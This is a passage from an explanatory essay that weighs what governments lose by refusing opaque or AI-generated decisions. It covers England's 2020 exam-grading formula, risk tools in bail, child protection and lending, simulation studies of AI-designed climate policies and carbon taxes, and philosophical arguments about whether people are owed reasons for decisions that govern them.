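England's exam grades in 2020 also came from a readable formula. After the pandemic closed schools, teachers ranked their pupils and predicted their grades, and the exam regulator adjusted the results to fit each school's past performance. If nobody at a school had earned a top grade in recent years, its best pupil was unlikely to get one, however good she was. The formula lowered about 39% of the A-level grades teachers had predicted. Classes with very few pupils kept their teachers' predictions, which helped private schools. Within days of the results, the government dropped the formula and used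 the teachers' grades.

Brookings blames conflicting aims for the English failure. The government wanted to prevent grade inflation school by school and to treat each pupil fairly, but the formula couldn't do both. If ministers had stated the first aim publicly beforehand, statisticians might have warned them what would happen. The model was simple enough to criticise, so the missing safeguard was early publication.

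The three famous cases show that a simple method can harm hundreds of thousands of people if it is applied without checks. A government that bans opaque models and makes no other changes could therefore still have another Robodebt. But the cases can't show whether opaque models cause less harm than simple rules. A simple rule's mistakes are easier to prove, so they may be more likely to become scandals, while people harmed by an opaque model may never find out.

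### Where the loss is likely to be large

The loss depends, as in medicine and driving, on the number of decisions, the gain from each and the share that a rule affects. Courts, lenders and welfare agencies make so many decisions that even small gains add up. If a child-protection tool prevented only 3 injury admissions per 1,000 children, less than a tenth of the Colorado estimate, an agency that screened 100,000 children a year would see about 300 more admissions a year if it refused the tool.

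The evidence differs most on the gain from each decision, and that gain depends on whether the rule bans every algorithm or only opaque ones.

| Decision | Loss if no algorithm is allowed | Loss if only interpretable models are allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Probably real, but its size depends on missing outcomes | Probably small, since a checklist did about as well |
| Sentencing | None detected while judges could depart from the scores | Unknown |
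| Child protection | Fairly well supported, but by one trial in one county | Probably small, since the successful tool was a logistic regression |
| Car loans | Well supported for the lender, smaller for society | Unknown, because the experiment compared automation with staff |
| Loans to people with short credit histories | Probably large for those who would otherwise be refused | Moderate or small if the model can use the same data |
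| Checks for benefit fraud | Unknown | Unknown |

Urgency raises the stakes in bail and child protection, because a court can't give back a month spent in jail and an agency can't undo a child's injury. In lending, a duty to explain decisions may add little burden, since American lenders must already tell applicants the main reasons they were refused.

The largest gap in the evidence is in welfare. An agency that checks only suspicious claims never learns how much fraud or error there is among the others, so it can't tell whether its model beats a simple rule or chance. It could find out by checking a few thousand claims at random each year, which would also show whether the model was flagging honest people.

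## What would be lost by refusing a climate policy written by AI?

Nobody can yet reliably quantify the loss. Researchers have built AI systems that write climate policies, but they have tested those policies only in simulations, and nobody has shown that one would beat the best plan a ministry could write itself. A randomised trial like the one in Colorado's child-protection service is hardly possible, since there is only one climate and a policy takes decades to change it.

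The simulations can still show where a gain might come from and how an apparent gain could be an illusion. In one economic model, requiring that no generation end up worse off removes most of a carbon tax's benefit, while limiting the tax to a simple formula removes very little. This suggests that the need for political acceptance may limit climate policy more than a lack of clever plans does. But the researchers tested only simple formulas, so their results don't show how much a very complicated policy could add.

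### How an AI system writes a climate policy

To write a climate policy, an AI system needs a simulator that predicts the effects of each candidate policy, a scoring rule that turns those effects into one number, and a search method that looks for the policy with the best score. People choose the simulator and the scoring rule, and the search produces the policy.

*GCAM-Gym* (Zhang, Tai et al., 2026) compares seven search methods on this task. It uses GCAM, an integrated assessment model, which is a computer simulation that links the economy, energy use and the climate so that researchers can compare climate policies. Each plan sets seven worldwide carbon prices, one for each five-year period from 2025 to 2060. One of the ready-made plans, for example, charges $45 per tonne of carbon dioxide in the first period, then $60, $80, $105, $130, $165 and $205.

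The most successful method was CMA-ES, a conventional optimiser that uses no language model or neural network. It scores six price paths, then draws six more that resemble the best of them. Four rounds use up its 24 trials. In the main language-model method, GPT-5.6 Sol suggests ten price paths, and a statistical search uses their scores to choose the other 14.

| Search method | Trials per run | Typical best score (closer to 0 is better) | Runs that found a plan meeting the 2°C target |
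|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional optimiser | 24 | −0.708 | 10 of 10 |
| Language model's suggestions, then statistical search | 24 | −0.847 | 10 of 10 |
| Statistical search alone | 24 | −0.900 | 10 of 10 |
| Random price paths | 24 | −0.918 | 8 of 10 |
| Language model choosing each price in turn | 3 | −1.045 | 6 of 10 |
| Neural network trained on a simplified simulator | 5 | −0.850 | 0 of 10 |

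The conventional optimiser beat the language-model method with the same number of trials, so a ban on language models would not have worsened the result here. The language-model method's lead over the statistical search alone could be due to chance. But the task was only to adjust seven numbers, which suits a numerical optimiser, and a language model could not use anything it may have learned about law, politics or technology.

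Every method in the table produces a readable plan, though the search may be hard to follow. Anyone with the records can replay the optimiser's trials and see which price paths scored best. The replay doesn't show why a price of, say, $130 in the 2040s scores better than $110, because that depends on how power stations, farms and the climate interact inside GCAM.

### The value judgements in the score

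The scoring rule gives each of seven five-year periods a four-part penalty, and a plan's score is the sum of these penalties. In one period, for example, the world might be 2.0°C warmer, carbon-tax revenue might be 1% of economic output, and the price of electricity might have risen by 15%.

| Part | Weight | What it measures | Penalty in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 0.40 | Degrees above 1.5°C, squared | 0.40 × 0.5² = 0.100 |
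| Cost | 0.30 | Carbon-tax revenue as a share of output, times 10 | 0.30 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.030 |
| Equity | 0.15 | Inequality in emissions per person between five world regions (0.3 in the example) | 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 |
| Price stability | 0.15 | Any rise in electricity prices beyond 5%, times 5 | 0.15 × 5 × 0.10 = 0.075 |

The penalty for this period is 0.25. If the temperature were 1.9°C instead, the climate part would fall from 0.100 to 0.064. That reduction of 0.036 equals the penalty for carbon-tax revenue of 1.2% of output. The weights therefore determine how much cost is worth accepting to avoid a given amount of warming, and no fact about the climate makes this trade-off the right one. Someone who worries more about people alive in 2100 would probably give the climate a larger weight, and the search would favour a different plan.

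These choices can matter more than the search method. The neural network in the comparison always chose a carbon price of zero. Its plan led to about 2.26°C of warming and missed the target, yet it scored −0.850, almost the same as the plans from the language-model method. A minister who saw only the scores might conclude that a carbon price of zero was a reasonable policy.

The definitions of the parts are as debatable as their weights. "Equity" measures emissions per person, not who pays for the policy, so a plan could score well while poor countries bore most of the cost. "Cost" is measured by tax revenue, which is a rough stand-in because a government can return that revenue to its citizens. If a very high carbon price ended all emissions, there would be no revenue and the cost would count as zero, however expensive the change had been. Readers could not learn any of this from the seven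 prices, so a government that published the plan without the scoring rule would leave out the plan's most political part.

### When the best score comes from a fault

One plan in the *GCAM-Gym* experiments apparently brought the temperature in 2060 down to −0.66°C, against a target of 2°C, and cut carbon dioxide in the air to 114 parts per million, compared with about 280 before industrialisation. The researchers traced these results to a check that was meant to test whether the simulator had solved its equations properly but changed the simulation itself. Without the check, the same plan gave 1.96°C and 468 parts per million.

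The 1.96°C figure isn't reliable either, because leaving out the check was a diagnostic test, not a proper repair. The researchers don't know whether the fault changed the ranking of the methods. Rescoring the old plans wouldn't tell them, because most of the methods used earlier scores to decide what to try next, and correct scores would have led those methods to try different plans. To find out, the researchers would have to repair the simulator and run the searches again.

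Faults like this are especially dangerous when a machine does the searching, because a search that tries many plans and keeps the highest scores will tend to pick any plan whose score a fault has inflated. An economist who tests three plans by hand may never trigger a fault. The scoring rule made this worse by giving a perfect climate score to any temperature below 1.5°C, even an impossible one. A reading of −0.66°C is obviously wrong, but if the fault had turned 1.96°C into 1.7°C, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

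In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Simulation for Environmental Policy Synthesis*, Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) point out that a policy found by simulation can only be as valid as the simulator. They worry especially about unprecedented conditions, such as a climate that has passed a tipping point. They also observe that it can be easier to recognise a disastrous policy than to confirm a good one, so simulations may be more useful for ruling plans out.

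A government could also test a plan in simulators that weren't used to find it. Rudd-Jones and colleagues count 29 integrated assessment models on a United Nations list. A plan that does well only in GCAM is probably exploiting some quirk of that model, so good results in five models would justify more trust. But the models may share mistaken assumptions, so five good results are weaker evidence than five independent experiments would be.

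### AI agents that negotiate a treaty

In RICE-N, another simulation, people write the rules for a climate negotiation and AI agents play the countries that have to follow them. Each agent runs an imaginary region and learns by trial and error what serves that region best. *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* (Zhang, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that two sets of rules greatly reduced warming with only a minor drop in production.

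*AI4GCC* (Wozny, Renting et al., 2023) describes an early version of one set of rules, called Basic Club. Every five simulated years, the regions propose levels of emission cuts and accept or reject one another's proposals. Each region must then cut emissions by at least the highest level it accepted. Regions with the same level form a club, which taxes imports from regions that cut less. For example, a club at level 9 puts a tariff of at least 3 on goods from a region at level 7, and a higher tariff on goods from a region at level 5.

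The simulated world warmed by 4.43°C over a century with no negotiation and by 2.09°C with Basic Club. But the basic rules did not let regions break their promises. When Wozny and colleagues let regions promise large cuts and then not make them, warming reached 3.20°C, which erased nearly half of the benefit. Real governments break such promises fairly often, and no world authority can stop them.

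Wozny and colleagues found that the simulation's sanctions did not affect the regions' rewards as they should have, so the experiment is weak evidence that tariffs would persuade countries to join a club.

Poorer regions paid slightly more for emission cuts in the version that allowed broken promises, and regions that depended heavily on carbon paid much more. Zhang, Williams and colleagues later reported that their rules shared the costs more equitably than having no negotiation. Both findings could be true, since costs can be shared more equitably than before and still burden poorer regions.

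A rule against opaque systems would exclude the simulated countries, whose behaviour is opaque, but not the treaty itself, which is easy to read and was written by people. Negotiators would then have to test a treaty with game theory, past experience or role-play among diplomats. Nobody has checked whether the simulated countries predict real governments better than these methods do, so it isn't clear that anything would be lost.

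### What chatbots propose

Officials are more likely to ask a chatbot for ideas than to run a simulator. Tokyo's metropolitan government already uses ChatGPT to help prepare policy, according to *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025).

Chatbots seem to give cautious advice. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarises a study of four chatbots' answers about nine environmental issues. The chatbots consistently proposed gradual changes over radical ones. Their answers also emphasised the responsibility of governments, gave less attention to businesses, investors and social justice, and largely omitted indigenous and local knowledge. A likely reason, according to Machen and Pearce, is that generative AI learns from historical data and so tends to favour the status quo.

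If a chatbot proposes roughly what the ministry would have done, the government loses very little by refusing its plan. Newer models could answer differently, though, and an official who asked for radical ideas would presumably get some. Small changes can also achieve more than large ones if they last. A modest carbon tax that survives three elections, for example, may cut emissions more than an ambitious one that the next government repeals.

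The loss could be larger in countries with few alternatives to AI. Integrated assessment models need detailed emissions and economic data, which many African countries don't have. In *AI-Driven Climate Policy Scenario Generation for Sub-Saharan Africa*, Badekale and Akinfaderin (2025) gave a small language model 94 documents from UN climate conferences and asked it for policy scenarios. They judged 30 of its 34 answers valid, meaning those answers addressed the request. A climate expert rated the valid answers 0.99 out of 1 for relevance, but only 0.76 for sticking to the documents.

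These ratings show that the model could write a relevant document, but not that any of the policies would work, because nobody estimated their effects on emissions or costs. The model was also tiny by current standards, so the study is a poor guide to what the best systems could do for a ministry with few staff.

### What a simple carbon tax gives up

*Using Machine Learning to Compute Constrained Optimal Carbon Tax Rules* (Kübler, Scheidegger and Surbek, 2025) provides the best available comparison between simple and more complicated climate policies. In its model economy, people start work at 20 and die at 80, and twelve age groups are alive at any time. Nobody knows in advance how much carbon dioxide future production will emit, or at what temperature climate damage will start to grow sharply.

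The researchers find the best tax in three steps. First, a neural network learns how households would save under any tax of a given type. Next, the researchers choose about 500 such taxes, simulate 10,000 possible futures for each, and fit a statistical model that predicts people's welfare under all the others. Finally, an ordinary optimiser picks the tax with the highest predicted welfare. The procedure runs in hours on a laptop.

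The neural network is hard to follow, but the result fits on one line:

tax = −0.01 + 0.43 × total past emissions

Total emissions start at 0.851 trillion tonnes of carbon, so the tax starts at about 0.36 in the model's units. If total emissions reached 1.6 trillion tonnes, the tax would be about 0.68.

This tax raises overall welfare by 1.6%, equivalent to people consuming 1.6% more throughout their lives. However, some older people alive when it begins lose up to 5%, while those born near 2100 gain about 4.8%. The researchers therefore looked for the best tax that leaves no generation worse off, and let the optimiser decide how much of the revenue each age group receives. Finally, they let the tax also depend on the carbon emitted by production and how close the climate is to its tipping point.

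| Policy | Gain in overall welfare | Average warming after 150 years | Largest expected loss for any generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No carbon tax | None | About 3°C | Not applicable |
| Best simple tax | 1.6% | About 2.7°C | Up to 5% |
| Best simple tax if no generation may lose | 0.42% | Just under 3°C | None |
| The same with two more inputs | 0.45% | Just under 3°C | None |

In this model, making the tax acceptable by requiring that nobody lose reduces the gain by 1.18 percentage points. That is about 40 times the 0.03-point reduction from simplifying the tax by leaving out the two extra inputs. The tax under which nobody loses starts at almost zero. Even if total emissions reached 1.6, it would be only about a quarter as high as the tax that lets some people lose.

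The 1.18 points probably understate the gain lost by making the policy acceptable. For the 1.6% tax, the researchers fixed the shares of revenue in advance and gave the largest to the youngest adults. If the optimiser had chosen these shares too, the gain from that tax could only have been the same or larger.

Some of the 1.6% may also come from how the tax revenue is distributed rather than from reduced climate damage. People born near 2100 gain 4.8%, although the tax reduces average climate damage by only about 1% of GDP even after 150 years. They benefit from a lower risk of the worst futures, in which damage could exceed 15% of GDP without a tax. But part of their gain probably comes from the revenue, about two-thirds of which goes to the younger half of the population.

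An opaque policy might add more than 0.03 points, because all the taxes tested are straight-line formulas with at most three inputs. Kübler and colleagues suggest testing curved ones next. An AI system might also set different prices for steel, beef and flights, or time each price rise to match the opening of new power lines. The model has one firm that makes one product, so it cannot measure any benefit such a policy might have.

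In the model, average climate damage without a tax is about 4% of GDP after 150 years. As a rough guide to scale, a perfect plan that prevented all of it at no cost would therefore raise average output by about 4% at that date. A clever policy could gain more in a model with more severe damage.

If public acceptance is the main obstacle, AI might help more by finding policies that people will accept. *Generative AI for climate governance and acceptability-constrained policy design*, by Manivannan, Spaiser and colleagues, proposes using language models to simulate how the public would respond to a policy before a government adopts it. A simulation might predict, for instance, that rural drivers would accept a fuel tax if they received the revenue. This would only be a forecast, so the government would still have to ask the drivers.

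### The cost of refusing or waiting

The loss from refusing an AI-written climate policy depends on what the government does instead. If it already has a sensible carbon tax, the loss may be small. If it has nothing ready and the refusal leads to years without a policy, most of the loss comes from that gap, which the government could avoid by adopting its own plan.

Officials who reject a readable plan can still learn from it. Suppose an AI system proposes insulating homes in the coldest regions before replacing their boilers. Staff can work out for themselves that a well-insulated house needs a smaller heating system, then include the idea in their own plan with a proper argument. Under a rule against adopting AI-written plans, they would then lose only the value of the parts that nobody could justify independently. They would lose more under a rule against using AI to search for policies,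 since they would never see the proposal.

A higher simulated score doesn't always make the AI plan the better choice. Suppose it appears to save $10 billion compared with the ministry's plan, but there is a 20% chance that the simulator is faulty and the plan would really lose $50 billion:

expected gain = 0.8 × $10 billion − 0.2 × $50 billion = −$2 billion

With these numbers, the ministry loses nothing by refusing the AI's plan, because its own plan has the higher expected value. If tests in other simulators reduced the chance of a serious fault from 20% to 5%, the expected gain from the AI's plan would become $7 billion, and the ministry would give that up by refusing. The numbers are invented, and a real ministry would struggle to estimate the chance of a fault, but the example shows why checking the simulator can be worth more than improving the search.

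Checking takes time, and carbon dioxide builds up while people wait. In the model of Kübler and colleagues, the world warms by 1.7°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or about 3,670 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Suppose an AI plan would cut world emissions by 10 billion tonnes a year more than the alternative, which is roughly a quarter of the current total. A five-year delay would add 50 billion tonnes:

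extra warming = 1.7°C × 50 ÷ 3,670 ≈ 0.02°C

This is a small amount of warming, but it would affect the whole world for centuries. It is also a high estimate of the loss, since China is the only country that emits as much as 10 billion tonnes a year. Even at that rate, a two-month delay to look for faults like the one in *GCAM-Gym* would add less than 0.001°C. A short delay for a specific test therefore seems to do little harm. But a delay until somebody can explain the whole system could last indefinitely, and the losses would keep growing.

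### Energy savings that a meter can confirm

AI already saves energy in ways unrelated to writing policy. Google reported in 2016 that a machine-learning system from its DeepMind laboratory had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%. In 2018, Google let a newer version control the cooling directly, which saved about 30% on average.

The evidence for these savings is much better than the evidence for the benefits of any AI-written climate policy. An operator can measure the savings by switching the system off for a week and comparing electricity use, without knowing why the network turned down a particular pump. If the system does something harmful, engineers notice a rising temperature within minutes and take over.

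Banning such a system would bring a definite loss, though it might be smaller than the headline figure. If cooling takes 10% of a data centre's electricity, a 30% saving on cooling is 3% of the total. Savings like these are a good reason to let AI run cooling systems. Supporters of AI sometimes also cite them as a reason to trust it with climate policy, but a national climate policy lacks the single owner, clear aim and constant feedback that a data centre has.

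### Democracy and the victims of inaction

Even a plan that worked might be bad for democracy. Machen and Pearce worry that AI will narrow the choices before public debate begins. An optimiser searches for the best solution to a given problem, but people disagree about what the problem is. Some want to cut emissions as cheaply as possible, and others see climate change as a reason to redistribute wealth or consume less.

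A search can produce more than one answer. In one part of the *GCAM-Gym* comparison, there were 15 recorded outcomes for which no other outcome was at least as good on both cost and temperature and better on one. With a repaired simulator, a parliament could choose from a list like this, deciding how much warming to accept for how much money. Publishing the weights could make the trade-offs clearer than they are when ministers settle them in private. But every plan on the list would be a path of carbon prices. The interface also has settings for subsidies, closing coal plants and removing carbon from the air, but these had no effect in the study, so the search could not have recommended them.

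Machen and Pearce also expect AI to change whose knowledge counts. A farming system that optimises yields and carbon storage may displace traditional practices that protect soil or wildlife in ways nobody has measured. Modellers and software engineers would gain influence at the expense of ecologists and local residents. This has already happened to some extent with integrated assessment models, so a ministry that refused AI and went back to its old models would still depend on modellers.

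Machen and Pearce's third concern is accountability. If an AI-written policy fails, the ministry can blame the software company, the company can blame the simulator, and the scientists who built the simulator can point out that they never recommended the policy. Machen and Pearce contrast this with a formal state of emergency, in which everyone at least knows who has taken extra powers. They fear that talk of a climate emergency could excuse the use of AI without that clarity or a time limit.

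They call for safeguards rather than a ban. They want governments to treat AI as one source of knowledge among many, develop it for specific tasks, let experts and the public debate both its results and the values built into it, and protect knowledge that is hard to quantify. These steps take time and money, but governments would probably lose less by taking them than by refusing to use AI, because the AI's plans would still be available.

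*Climate Change and the Political Pathways of AI* (Coeckelbergh and Sætra, 2023), cited by Machen and Pearce, presents the choice as a dilemma between technocracy (rule by experts) and democracy. A government that leaves climate policy to experts and AI may act quickly, but citizens lose control over decisions that affect their jobs, homes and travel. If it waits for citizens to agree, it may act too late. The dilemma is less severe if AI can speed up democratic decisions. An article summarised in The Living Library's *Artificial intelligence climate change and innovative democratic governance* argues that, under certain conditions, AI tools could help citizens take part and build support for rapid change. For example, a tool might sort 50,000 comments on a new power line so that planners could answer the main objections in weeks.

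The strongest reply to the democratic objections is that inaction also harms people, many of whom have no vote, including children, people not yet born, and people in poor countries that emit very little. Wozny and colleagues estimate that extreme heat that used to occur once a decade would occur 9.4 times a decade in their simulated world without an agreement and 5.6 times under Basic Club. In the model of Kübler and colleagues, protecting everyone alive today shrinks the gain for the last generations from about 4.8% to 1.4%. A policy that every current voter accepts may therefore leave future people much worse off than they could have been.

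This reply supports stronger climate policy in general more than it supports policy written by AI. If a parliament rejects an AI plan and passes its own carbon tax, the refusal harms only the people the AI plan would have protected and the tax does not. That may be very few people, or none if the AI plan's advantage came from a fault. The reply is much more convincing against a government that rejects the AI plan in the name of democracy and then passes nothing.

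## Are people owed reasons even when an opaque system decides better?

Philosophers disagree about whether a better result makes up for a missing explanation. The case for giving reasons is strongest when people can't escape a government's power and nobody can check the results of its decisions, as with climate policy, and weakest in medicine, where a trial can show that a treatment works. Philosophers who demand reasons mostly want to know who decided, by which rules and on what evidence. A government can often tell people this without explaining every step inside a neural network.

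### Power that people can check

Lazar makes the most complete case for reasons. His argument has four steps:

1. Anyone with power over others must use it properly and be entitled to it, even if the results are good.
2. The people who authorise that power must be able to tell whether it meets these standards.
3. They can't tell unless the powerful can explain their decisions.
4. So anyone who exercises power through an opaque system must be able to explain how they use it to decide.

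Lazar defines power as one-way control over other people's prospects, options or beliefs. For example, the head of the company behind COMPAS could influence bail decisions in dozens of places by telling its engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Using power properly means keeping within set limits, following rules that people can know in advance, treating like cases alike and letting people challenge the result. Being entitled to power normally means having the community's authorisation, usually given democratically. Lazar thinks people would have good reason to overthrow even a wise and kind dictator.

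The publicity requirement is that people must be able to check whether power over them is used legitimately. Lazar imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them, and keeps no record. A constable then orders a resident to pick up litter that she didn't drop. He can't prove that he holds the job, so she seems to have no reason to obey him, even though the town did appoint him. Lazar similarly argues that people who can't tell whether officials treat them as equals aren't living as equals, even if every decision is fair.

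The explanations he asks for cover the rules a system applies, the data its designers trained it on, the value judgements built into it and the people responsible for it. They should also show whether a tiny change in the input would have reversed the result. A government owes these explanations mainly to the community as a whole, so it doesn't have to explain every decision as it makes it, but it has to be able to explain the system on demand, in terms a reasonably competent citizen can follow. Where publication would help people cheat, it can explain the system to citizens' elected representatives instead.

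The step from checking decisions to explaining them is the easiest to doubt. The town could solve its problem by publishing the constables' names, without explaining how the computer picked them. Much of Lazar's list can also be checked without an explanation. An auditor can test whether a network treats like cases alike by changing an applicant's race and rerunning the network, and Lazar himself recommends such tests. Krishnan, as summarised by Buijsman, adds that comparing results between groups can reveal discrimination without explaining the model. But comparing groups won't show a refused applicant what went wrong in her own case.

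Lazar has another argument that does apply to the model's inner workings. Lazar thinks someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does well has less control over her life than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Likewise, a community that relies on a system nobody understands governs itself less.

The horoscope example is persuasive partly because horoscopes don't work. A driver who follows a satnav with a good record has chosen the destination and has good reason to trust the route, even if she doesn't know how the satnav plans it. A community with similar evidence about an AI system would be more like the driver.

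Lazar's argument also applies to companies, but less strongly than to a state body such as a welfare agency. A social media platform that enforces copyright law is doing a job the state would otherwise do, so it has much the same duties as the state. An ordinary company, such as a shop that sends out coupons, must be able to show that it has permission to act, but the standards for using power properly may not apply to it.

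### Reasons that come from the law

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) draws on a narrower argument by Beckman, Hultin Rosenberg and Jebari about officials and courts. Officials get their authority from laws that an elected parliament has passed. Citizens can tell whether officials are carrying out those laws only if they can see the reasons that connect the law to the facts of each case.

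The police can fine a driver because they measured her car going faster than the speed limit, but not because she drives a sports car and sports car drivers often speed. A machine-learning system sorts people by their resemblance to past cases, so an official who follows it uncritically may end up doing something like fining the driver for having a sports car.

The three philosophers conclude that governments may use opaque systems if the decision to use them is itself public and reasoned, and if people can appeal to a body that doesn't automate its own decisions. They also see no need for an AI system to give reasons where officials never gave any. A police officer who matches a driver to her licence photo can't say much about how he recognised her, so a roadside camera's match doesn't need an explanation either.

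This argument is about carrying out laws rather than making them, so it largely doesn't apply to a climate plan passed by parliament. But if parliament let an agency set carbon prices, the agency would need reasons that connected its prices to the aims in the law. "The system gave these prices the highest score" would not be enough unless the score measured those aims.

### Reasons people need to run their lives

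Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases that right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to plan around the rules that govern them and to speak up for themselves when something goes wrong. Suppose an agency awards a disability benefit partly by the hours of care a person needs. An applicant has to know this to see why she should keep a diary of her care before she applies. If the agency then turns her down because it recorded 5 hours a week instead of 15, she has to know that reason to see that her diary can show the mistake.

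Vredenburgh's argument concerns hierarchical institutions that people have not freely chosen to join, including most of government. It also depends on her claim that the right to an explanation imposes a tolerable burden. If an opaque system's benefits were large enough, giving them up could be intolerable, in which case her argument would no longer support the right.

If an opaque AI system set carbon prices, a published schedule of those prices would give people most of what they need to plan. A steel company that knows the carbon price for 2035 can decide whether to build a cleaner furnace, even if nobody knows why the system chose that price. If the system reset the price every week, the company would have to guess future prices.

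Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that people have no such right in most cases. They accept that explanations sometimes matter, but think a general right is often unnecessary, impossible to satisfy or misdirected. They seem right about decisions that people can use without understanding, such as flood warnings. But the self-advocacy argument is much harder to dismiss when someone has lost a benefit and could get it back by correcting a mistake.

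### Public reason

Maclure bases a duty to explain on public reason, an idea developed by the philosopher John Rawls. It holds that people who disagree about religion and morality should justify political power to one another with reasons everyone could reasonably accept. Maclure concludes that the law should require organisations to be able to explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

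Da Silva (2023) replies in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* that if public reason requires people to know how a tool works, it would also rule out lithium, which doctors prescribe without fully knowing how it works. If it requires only good reasons for allowing the tool, an opaque tool can meet that requirement, because regulators can point to clinical trials, safety reviews and professional guidelines.

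Da Silva imagines an AI tool that has done well for years with many kinds of patients. A post hoc explanation then gives a bizarre account of which facts drive the tool's recommendations. He would investigate the account but keep using the tool, because patients do better with it than they did before.

This argument is convincing for medicine, at least for the lower-risk tools Da Silva mainly has in mind. The argument depends on institutions that test tools before and after doctors start using them. No comparable institution can test a climate policy before a country adopts it, so the good reasons would have to come from somewhere else.

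### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors should put accuracy first when the underlying causes are poorly understood, as they often are in medicine. He gives aspirin and lithium as examples. Most patients would presumably choose a treatment that works better for unknown reasons over a fully explained one that works less well.

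Chan, whom Buijsman quotes, thinks doctors must be able to explain a diagnosis or treatment to respect patients' dignity and autonomy. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable systems against the charge that preferring them is a "lethal prejudice". An earlier version of the paper points out that doctors may prefer a system they understand to a more accurate one they don't.

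Buijsman's own reply accepts London's aim of getting the best results. He describes an experiment by Spatola in which people solved puzzles with a chatbot's help. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much after its accuracy dropped. Explanations may therefore help people notice when a good system goes wrong. But Buijsman reports that the standard post hoc methods, such as lists of the most important factors, have done little or nothing to improve people's decisions.

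Lazar answers London in two ways. One is that the argument proves too much, because it would also excuse a dictator who governed well. The other is that medicine has three features that many uses of power lack:

- Doctors can measure whether a treatment works, including in randomised trials.
- Patients have good reasons to trust their doctors.
- Doctors and patients want the same thing, which is for the patient to get better.

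Climate policy does badly on all three. Nobody can test a climate policy in a trial. People trust a doctor partly because of her training and her profession's record, but AI systems have no record of writing successful climate policies. People's interests also conflict. In Kübler and colleagues' model, for instance, the carbon tax that raised overall welfare most left some older people worse off. London's argument therefore doesn't carry over from medicine to the climate plan.

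Nobody can test the ministry's own plan in a trial either, and it will also hurt some people to help others. But the staff can say why they chose it. If they assumed that heat pumps would halve in price, a critic can show that this is unlikely and ask them to change the plan. Critics of the AI plan could also examine the simulator and the scoring rule, but nobody could tell them which assumption had led to a particular carbon price.

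A tool can also have some of Lazar's three features and lack others. A randomised trial of the child-protection tool in Colorado suggested that it reduced injuries. But a parent and the agency may want very different things, and a parent under investigation has little reason to trust the agency blindly. She could fairly ask for an explanation even if the tool makes children safer on average.

### How great must the benefits be?

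Lazar accepts that good results can sometimes override everything else. If the legitimate authorities are set on a terrible course, acting without proper authority may be permissible when it is the only way to do the right thing. Without such "overwhelming substantive justification", he thinks power must meet all his standards.

He doesn't say how large a benefit must be to count as overwhelming, but his wording suggests at least two conditions. The goal must be extremely valuable, and overriding the standards must be necessary to achieve it. The second condition means that the only relevant benefit is what the AI plan would achieve beyond the best plan people can explain, which is the opportunity cost.

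A third condition should probably be that people have good evidence of the benefit. Otherwise, anyone who wanted to avoid scrutiny could promise enormous gains. That promise would be easiest to make about policies that nobody can test, which are the ones that most need scrutiny.

The climate plan is currently far from meeting these conditions, because nobody has shown that it would beat the best plan a ministry could write. The answer would be different if a government's only alternative to an AI plan was no climate policy, and several independent models all predicted that the plan would prevent a catastrophe.

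Lazar also says that legitimacy comes in degrees. This fits awkwardly with the idea that only an overwhelming benefit can make up for a failure to explain, because some failures are much worse than others. If parliament debates and passes a readable plan that leaves unexplained only why one carbon price is $130 and not $110, citizens still know who decided and can vote them out. If a ministry imposes the plan and keeps the scoring rule secret, citizens know almost nothing. It would make sense to demand a far greater benefit in the second case.

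### Are people any easier to understand?

Lazar discusses an objection from Zerilli and colleagues, who suspect that critics of opaque AI apply a double standard. People often don't know why they made a decision, and the reasons they give may be made up afterwards. A judge might sincerely say that she refused bail because of the defendant's record when she was really influenced by his appearance. If her decision is acceptable, the objection goes, an opaque system's should be too.

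Lazar replies that nobody needs to read the judge's mind, because a court can show which procedure she followed, what evidence she heard, what reasons she gave and whether she had the authority to decide. Maclure adds that institutions make up for the weaknesses of individuals. The defendant can appeal, and other judges will then examine the stated reasons.

This reply preserves the demand for reasons but also makes it easier for AI to meet. If a court can explain a decision without knowing what happened in the judge's brain, an agency should be able to explain one without knowing what happened in every part of a neural network. Lazar more or less accepts this, saying that the procedural explanations he wants are already technically feasible.

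There are still good grounds for asking more of AI than of human officials. A lawyer can question an official about a strange decision and may catch her contradicting herself. An official who stereotypes people relies on a few familiar traits, such as race or sex, while a network can pick up on any pattern in the data, including ones nobody would think to look for. A fault in a widely used program also affects every court that uses it, whereas one judge's dislike of tattoos harms only the defendants in her court.

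### Robbins's catch

Robbins agrees that some decisions need reasons, but he thinks this depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. A doctor who orders a biopsy of a mole doesn't have to say exactly what made it look dangerous, so an AI system that does the job better shouldn't have to either. He also mentions software that detected cardiac arrest in emergency calls with 93% accuracy, compared with 73% for human operators, and about 30 seconds faster. Requiring explanations would have needlessly kept it out of use, although Robbins notes a worry that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves.

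Refusing a loan does need reasons. Robbins argues that an explanation is useful only if somebody can judge whether its reasons are acceptable. But if people already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write them into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning. He therefore concludes that machine learning shouldn't make decisions that need reasons.

This problem is less serious than it looks, because people can know which reasons are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. A lender may be sure that income, debts and missed payments are relevant and that race and height are not, but have no idea how much weight to give a payment missed four years ago. A model can learn that from 100,000 old loans, and a person can then check that it used only acceptable facts. Similarly, people can agree that warming, cost and fairness all matter in the climate plan without knowing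 which schedule of carbon prices best meets those concerns.

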